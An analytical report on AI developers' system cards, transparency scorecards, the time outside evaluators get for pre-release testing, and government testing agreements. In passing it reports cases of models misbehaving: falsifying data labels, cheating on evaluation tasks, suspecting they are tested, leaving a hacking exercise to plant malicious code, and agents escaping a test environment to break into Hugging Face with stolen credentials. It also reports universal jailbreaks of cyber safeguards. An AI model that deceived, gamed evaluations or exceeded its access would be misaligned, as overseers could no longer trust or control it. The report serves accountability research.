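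OpenAI reports bad news in both cards, but not always prominently. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six most important things to know, and in the first, OpenAI admits that the model goes beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did. The Astra summary also says that monitors can learn less from the model's written reasoning than they could from GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the result of UK AISI's attack on the GPT-5.6 safeguards appears only on page 77. In every round of testing up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests, often within hours. The opening summary omits this result, though it describes OpenAI's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release.

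### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The main complaint in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is also that worrying results appear under a reassuring headline. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models.

Anthropic's card reports UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all three declines, but Simula thinks it gave them too little prominence. Simula's researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card and concluded that the problem is common to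 the frontier developers.

They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on in-house test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Again, they saw similar practices at the other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data and inflate the scores. But it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

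*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous generation of models. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, using everything the companies had disclosed about their flagship models, not only the cards. The table gives the share of available points that five of the companies earned on some subjects.

| Subject (points available) | Anthropic, Claude 4 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | Meta, Llama 4 | xAI, Grok 3 |
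|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data (12) | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power and its environmental cost (9) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| The model's design (4) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks and safeguards but told readers very little about how they had built their models. Meta did roughly the reverse, partly because it let anyone download Llama 4. Google did not report its risk tests when it released Gemini 2.5, and it did not name the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks.

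Google looked closer to OpenAI and Anthropic in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its expert panel gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each a C+ for risk assessment, but judged Google's model cards slightly less detailed than the other two companies'.

### Page counts

In July 2026, people compared the latest system cards by page count: 319 for Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6, 26 for Gemini 3 and about 160 for Meta's. The GPT-5.6 count dates from 3 July, when OpenAI was still limiting the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The card OpenAI published at the public launch on 9 July has 80 numbered pages.

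Differences in length this large matter, because a developer can hardly describe dozens of tests, with their methods and results, in 26 pages. Beyond that, length is a poor guide, since a long card can still bury important results. The GPT-5.6 card has about 11 pages on each of the three dangerous capabilities but only one paragraph on UK AISI's success in breaking the safeguards. That paragraph is probably more useful to someone judging the launch than several pages of charts. Simula criticised the longest card in the comparison for understating how serious its own findings were.

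Some of the length is also advertising. Wan and colleagues point out that companies gain customers by publishing capability scores, but may expose themselves to lawsuits by publishing risks. Twelve of the 13 companies in their index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

Counting pages is becoming less practical. The GPT-5.6 card covers three models and the Fable 5 card covers two, so pages per card and pages per model give different results. OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page and has kept revising it. One revision removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how a test will grade or monitor them. OpenAI said it removed the chart to reduce confusion, and it added examples of the model's reasoning in the same update.

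A better measure is how much of a card outsiders could check, and nearly every company did badly by that measure in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and that no company had done so for its safeguard tests.

### What the scorecards found

The scorecards cover more than system cards, but they are the only attempts to quantify disclosure across many companies. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only evidence the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Every company reported what its models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the kinds of risk in the commitments. Even OpenAI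 lost the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, which are among the most basic things a system card is meant to report.

A low score there does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only in the commitment on public reporting had the companies promised to publish evidence of what they did. Some high scores are also uninformative. Developers of text-only models received full marks on watermarking images and sound, which their models could not produce.

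Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their work cannot show a trend. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can, up to a point, because researchers from Stanford and other universities have produced three editions. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their methods for both later editions, so these averages alone do not show that transparency improved and then collapsed.

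In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. These reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, as Bommasani and colleagues had said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they would. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and several of the others were stricter. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the changed criteria when it announced the fall in scores.

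The mix of companies changed too. Four of the 13 in 2025 were new to the index and scored poorly: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Still, some of the decline is probably real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37), while IBM and Writer improved under the same new rules. A few changes don't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before explained the stages of their training, though the questions about those stages had stayed largely the same.

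Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped taking part.

The main scorecard for 2026 comes from the Future of Life Institute. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 on the American scale, where an A is 4.0), Google DeepMind a C (2.01), Meta a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai and Alibaba a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below a C+, and the institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in its text. In early December, this was still the latest edition on the institute's home page.

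On risk assessment, the panel praised OpenAI for the breadth of its tests and Anthropic for its work on scheming and on models that do AI research. It found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose testing it considered the best in the industry, the panel had to rely on the companies' own reports of the results.

### Why the scorecards disagree

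| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency index, change from 2024 to 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Down 14 | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Down 5 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 76.7% | Down 6 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | Down 29 | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53.3% | Up, to 95 | Not graded |

IBM had an average result on the White House commitments but the highest score in the history of the transparency index. The two scorecards mostly measure different things. In the transparency index, 34 of the 100 points concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, and IBM earned all of them. Only ten points concern risks and the model's safeguards, so a frontier developer could publish an excellent safety report and barely improve its score.

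Meta's transparency score fell by almost half in 2025, but the company rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 ranking. These results are compatible because the score concerns Llama 4, while the ranking covers the fuller safety framework and additional testing that came later.

The two teams also gave credit by different standards. Simula compared three companies and praised Anthropic for disclosing more about contamination than its rivals. Wan and colleagues applied a fixed standard and gave no company the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Anthropic can disclose more than its rivals and still fall short of that standard, although the two teams also looked at different models.

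Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into being scored. In 2025, after the transparency researchers sent companies their initial marks, the companies clarified or added information, and the average rose by 9.7 points. A company that responds carefully will look more transparent than an equally open one that doesn't respond. The Future of Life Institute goes further and counts participation in its survey as an indicator. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Its grades therefore partly measure agreement with a particular view of AI policy.

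Finally, graders disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their marks, and the transparency team on 89.4%. The institute's panellists decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer could score well on it without ever having published a system card.

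### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and data, citing competition and safety. The promises of 2023 and 2024 allow both reasons. Each reason justifies some omissions, but together they do not justify everything missing from the cards.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason for not publishing a model's design or the exact recipe for its training data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources, and that companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM disclosed all of this anyway, but it had far less to protect than a frontier developer, since it estimated the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for what OpenAI left out of the Astra card, because the three sources it had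 named for GPT-5.6 were too general for a competitor to learn much from and had already been public for eight weeks.

Companies have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the questions and answers in a biological weapons test, because people could misuse them. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since they may end up in later models' training data. Neither concern applies to the number of questions, the test conditions or the names of outside evaluators. A company could also show the sensitive parts privately to an independent auditor, a kind of review that the Future of Life Institute's panel found almost nowhere.

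The usual argument for saying little about how a company protects its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is security. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on this from 11 of the 16 companies. A year later, in the transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, some because the researchers had asked. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies can evidently describe their precautions in general terms without believing that doing so helps thieves.

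None of these reasons explains why Anthropic stopped publishing some details about contamination, or why OpenAI left UK AISI's jailbreaks out of its opening summary even though it had judged the result safe to print on page 77. Fear of lawsuits or of bad headlines on launch day would explain these choices better, but there is no direct evidence of either.

Some results are missing from system cards because the developer never ran the test, not because it kept the results secret. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do at steps towards causing serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies whose flagship models it graded in 2026 ran such a trial on those models.

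## Do outside experts still test models, and do they have enough time?

Outside experts still test OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models before release, and some now see more of a model than testers did in 2023. Google and xAI also report outside tests but don't name the testers, and Meta mentioned no outside tests for Llama 4. The bigger problem is time, because named evaluators have mostly had between three days and three weeks. Testing periods have varied a lot and haven't steadily shrunk, but two of the shortest on record were for major 2026 releases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

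### From contract to publication

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows how an outside test can run. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and on 10 July OpenAI gave it a first *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model still in development. METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself out of its developer's control or carry out strategic sabotage. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR published its own report, and OpenAI summarised the findings in the system card. The dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of publicly stated testing times that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

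METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. No other report on METR's website had needed such approval. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared for the evaluation. In effect, it accepted less freedom to publish in return for more insight into the model.

Other developers divide the work with outside testers differently. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of eight companies, outside groups send Anthropic a summary of their first findings. Anthropic then tries to reproduce those findings and compares them with its own. Google pays its testers for their time and lets them choose their methods, but its own staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. OpenAI also pays some of its private evaluators, and it told the institute that payment does not depend on the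 findings.

Outside testing can also cause harm. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of other organisations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a security company that works with it on such evaluations. The test systems had been connected to the internet by mistake.

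### What testers can see

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra that had not been trained to refuse biological requests, and switched off its filters during the capability tests. SecureBio also tested a version with the safeguards on, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to both versions let the same evaluator measure what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block.

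How quickly testers can query a model matters too, as Apollo Research's tests of Astra show. Apollo looks for deception and sabotage, and in one simulated research task it found Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance (0.9983¹⁰⁰) of seeing no falsified labels. Apollo could do 10,000 runs because OpenAI let it send large numbers of queries and read the model's written reasoning, though only for two days.

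Apollo also wanted to know how often Astra suspected that it was in a test, which can make good behaviour less convincing. It could compare Astra only with GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model released in between. UK AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could read that model's full reasoning but not that of the older models. Evaluators also need to see the reasoning of earlier models to measure a trend.

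Some questions are hard to answer without the company's own results. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI told METR that nothing in OpenAI's internal results contradicted METR's findings on GPT-5. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found so much cheating on its software tasks that it did not consider its main measurement robust. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results and on incident reports from OpenAI.

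OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies a special interface for testing GPT-5.6's safeguards. The testers could read the reasoning of the automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers and see immediately how the filters had labelled each message. Real attackers don't get this feedback, so the testers could find weak points faster. The companies that tested Astra also got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards.

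This is more than most testers of GPT-4 had, but it is far from full access. Charnock and colleagues class access to a version without refusals, or to one with visible reasoning, as black-box, and feedback from OpenAI's filters as grey-box. None of the companies that described their access to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 reported letting outsiders train a model further or examine its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues argue that such access can reveal abilities that prompting alone misses. It also makes leaks of trade secrets more damaging, though they think companies could manage that risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

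### Who can stop publication

Under the terms OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute in 2025, a non-disclosure agreement covers results from pre-release testing, and evaluators need prior approval to publish them. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary it plans to publish but has the final say over the system card's contents. Once a model is public, evaluators can test that version and publish without approval, but they no longer have the special access that made the earlier tests useful.

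Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review, which can lead to redactions. A company is unlikely to announce that it has blocked a report, so outsiders can't tell how often these vetoes affect what gets published. OpenAI sometimes makes its own summaries easy to check. In the GPT-5.6 card, it linked to METR's full report, dated 26 June 2026, next to its summary and included METR's complaint about cheating.

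Developers also influence testing in a less visible way, by choosing which testers to invite back. OpenAI argues that its long relationships with red-teaming companies improve the testing, because the testers already know its policies and safeguards and can refine their attacks from one launch to the next. This is plausible, but it also means that a red-teaming company's future work depends on the client whose product it is criticising.

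### Who tests for which developer

| Model | Outside testers and what they tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | SecureBio (biology), Irregular (cyberattacks), Apollo Research (deception and sabotage), Gray Swan (malicious instructions hidden in content), UK AISI (alignment and monitoring), four unnamed companies (jailbreaks) |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, July 2026) | SecureBio (biology), Irregular (cyberattacks), METR (AI research), Apollo Research (deception and sabotage), UK AISI (cyberattacks, alignment, monitoring and safeguards), four unnamed companies (jailbreaks) |
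| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | METR (AI research), Epoch AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research (misaligned behaviour) |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Unnamed testers, subjects not stated |
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | None mentioned |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Unnamed groups (autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons and effects on society) |

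OpenAI has the broadest list of outside evaluators, but it is uneven. All five named evaluators of GPT-5.6 reported on Sol, the flagship, and none on the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI reasoned that its conclusion on the most dangerous level of cyber capability carried over to the smaller models because they are weaker. That reasoning is sensible for capabilities but less obviously so for safeguards, because OpenAI did not give all three models the same ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI also listed Microsoft's red team, which contributed more than 70 experts but belongs to OpenAI's largest investor.

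The GPT-5.6 card's section on AI self-improvement included an evaluation by METR, but the same section of the Astra card contains only OpenAI's own tests. The Astra card's account of jailbreak testing also doesn't mention UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. It covers OpenAI's automated attacks, SecureBio's tests and the work of the four private companies, which found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a technique had to get past the policies, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how much of the model's ability it preserved. Both omissions may have innocent explanations, but they leave readers with less independent evidence on these subjects about Astra than about GPT-5.6, a weaker model released eight weeks earlier.

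Anthropic also uses outsiders to test its models' ability to do research. *METR*, a page summarising the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task based on unpublished machine-learning work, so the model could not simply have remembered the answers. This makes the test more informative than many public benchmarks. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test them. It also found that the model judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

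There is less evidence on the other three companies, and it is older. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. By the end of the year it reported some for Grok 4. Outsiders can't confirm this apparent progress without the testers' names or findings. Google reported tests on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 6 May, a date six weeks after the public could first use the model.

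### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, which was about to launch. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

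Automation reasonably explains part of the cut, because a company can repeat a known test much faster when software runs and grades it. It helps less with the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where people searched for two months before finding something they had not thought to measure.

The table lists the testing windows that companies or evaluators have made public. Most come from miclchen's collection, and the later OpenAI entries come from the system cards. Red-teamers and evaluators do different work, so their windows are not directly comparable.

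| Model and release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Red-teamers | Recruited from seven months before; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About ten weeks |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
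| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally available June 2025 | Unnamed groups | Three to five weeks at most |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unnamed testers | More than five weeks at most |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
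| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four red-teaming companies | 36 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

Trends are most fairly judged by following the same tester with the same developer. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5, and two weeks with a coding model that autumn. These times don't show a simple decline after the Financial Times report. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to 8 days, then fell to 3 working days, all within about four months. That record is short, but the drop at the end is concerning.

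The four companies that tested GPT-5.6 started on 3 June, 36 days before its public launch. That period includes the time when OpenAI held back the wider release at the US government's request, so the testers might have had less time before a normal launch.

A code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives at least 20 working days as the appropriate period for most kinds of evaluation, and a voluntary industry standard called AEF-1 uses the same figure for substantially new systems. No named evaluator in the table had that long for its tests. METR came closest with GPT-5. There were exactly 20 working days between its first checkpoint and the release, but its evaluation took only three weeks of that time.

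### What a short window rules out

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests and try simple attacks, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat a run that failed. Short evaluations therefore tend to miss dangerous abilities, because a model that fails a hurried test may succeed in a better one.

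Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. UK AISI's three working days were also well short of the one to two weeks it normally allows for automated tests and a checked report.

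Short tests can still find serious problems. For Astra, UK AISI built a new evaluation in which the model faces a difficult hacking exercise and apparently has internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 simulated runs, Astra went outside the exercise and misbehaved, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. But UK AISI had too little time to finish another set of tests, on whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo, which had three days, did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction, because the time was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

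A model's score can also depend on when and how outside experts test it. In the GPT-5.6 card, Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. In the Astra card, eight weeks later, the same model had solved 34 of 226 (15%). The set of challenges had changed and OpenAI does not explain the difference, so extra time may not have caused the rise.

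Testing can also end before the release version is ready. METR had access only to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said its other outside testers had confirmed that this version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. That is useful evidence, but UK AISI, which had found the universal jailbreak, did not get to check the fix.

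Giving testers more time has drawbacks. Company staff have to supervise the tests, and a launch may slip. The developer may also change the model so much over 20 working days that early results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better access can make up for some lost time. For example, if testers can read the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to estimate how often it will give a dangerous answer. But better access does not help much if testers have no time to use it, and it cannot replace the weeks they need to invent a new experiment.

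### How much faster do releases come?

The next table shows the number of days between each developer's main releases, including previews that the public could use. It leaves out smaller updates such as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Including them would shorten several of the gaps.

| Developer | Releases counted | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 | 426, 122, 168, 48, 113, 126, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 |
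| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 237, 108, 249, 87, 130, 56, 73 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 71, 300, 104, 238, 93 |
| xAI | Grok 1, Grok 2, Grok 3, Grok 4 | About 280, 188, 142 |
| Meta | Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 4 | 275, 352 |

OpenAI clearly sped up, with the average gap between releases falling from 114 days for its 2025 models to 68 days for its 2026 models. Anthropic's gaps averaged 198 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 87 days over the following year. Google's show no clear pattern up to February 2026. Meta was not releasing Llama models faster, and has since moved to a new family. In early September, Willison (2026) quoted a benchmark comparison that placed Astra behind both Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3, so all three companies had recent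 flagships on the market at the same time.

One weakness of the count is that it treats small and large releases alike. Version numbers don't reliably show the difference, because companies choose them as they like. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 was smaller or larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, depending on the task. A smaller step may need less testing, but OpenAI moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity between two releases only 56 days apart, so a short gap does not reliably mean a small change in risk.

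When a developer releases models more often, an outside evaluation takes up more of the time between releases. A three-week evaluation would take up about 12% of the interval if the developer released a model every six months (26 weeks), and 50% if it released one every six weeks. For an evaluation of 20 working days, or four weeks, those shares would be 15% and 67%. At OpenAI's average pace in 2026, a three-week evaluation would take up about 31% of the time between releases.

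More frequent releases also increase the burden on evaluators, because the same few organisations test for several developers. If five developers each release a model every six months, and each model needs three weeks from one team, a single team can test them all in 15 weeks and has 11 left to design new tests. If all five release every six weeks, the testing needs two and a half teams doing nothing else.

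A three-week outside test may delay a model's launch, since evaluators need a nearly finished model, but it does not have to slow development by three weeks, because the developer can train its next model in the meantime. A fast release schedule does not by itself force a short test either, and how long testers get is still partly the developer's choice. OpenAI gave METR only 7 days with GPT-4.5, which came 168 days after the previous release in the table, but it gave its red-teaming companies 36 days with GPT-5.6, which came after a gap of 77 days.

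### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers on 8 October, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

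The dispute concerns METR's work on an incident that July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was part of the job, and that OpenAI had cited the manner of that communication as the reason for the dismissal without giving details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

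On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called them a breach of trust. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

The two accounts could both be true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information that the contract or company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly when the disclosure is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot judge whether either happened here without seeing the messages or the policy.

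The researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They had just lost their jobs, so they are hardly neutral. But evaluators have good reason to take the warning seriously, because they depend on what a developer's staff are willing to tell them. When cheating spoiled METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6, METR based its verdict largely on information from OpenAI.

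## Do governments still get to test models before release?

The British and American governments still test many leading models before release, and CAISI has agreements with five companies, up from two in 2024. But the public now learns less from the American tests. CAISI stopped publishing its findings in June 2026, and the White House has not released the text of its new review process. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American officials had tested them, though it reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

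### From two agreements to five

Developers first promised Britain early access in June 2023, but by April 2024 three of the four major developers had reportedly not kept their promises. That month the British and American institutes agreed to work together. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute shared its results with the American one. The American institute did not get its own agreements with developers until August.

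The institutes ran their first joint tests in the autumn, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out in full on 5 December. They wrote and published a report with scores for each model, four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. Both reports compared the model with earlier ones on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covered the safeguards.

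In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed their missions. Britain announced in February that its institute would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the renamed US institute, CAISI, as a break with regulation. It would focus mainly on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI seemed likely to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it kept testing models.

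On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running in updated form. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI action plan. The announcement does not quote the terms, so outsiders can't tell what changed for OpenAI and Anthropic.

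Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which UK AISI also asks for, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part. In classified settings, specialists can use secret knowledge, such as how foreign intelligence services attack computer networks, to write tests that a company could not, but the results may then have to stay secret too.

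By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The number is hard to interpret because NIST does not say how many models it covers, how deep the evaluations went or how many took place before release.

### The executive order of June 2026

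According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model only to selected institutions in April 2026, so they could prepare for a wider release. The model's skill at finding security flaws worried officials in Washington, and the Trump administration began to plan a review of new models. The plan was delayed for weeks by arguments inside the administration over how strict and how compulsory the review should be. President Trump signed the order on 2 June.

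The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the review, which starts with a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The test is a classified benchmark developed by the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting other officials.

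A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on will count. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though several news reports described them as a period before public release. A company that uses all 30 days and then gives its partners a few weeks will therefore wait considerably longer than a month to launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offers the government two days also stays within the terms. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm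 BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

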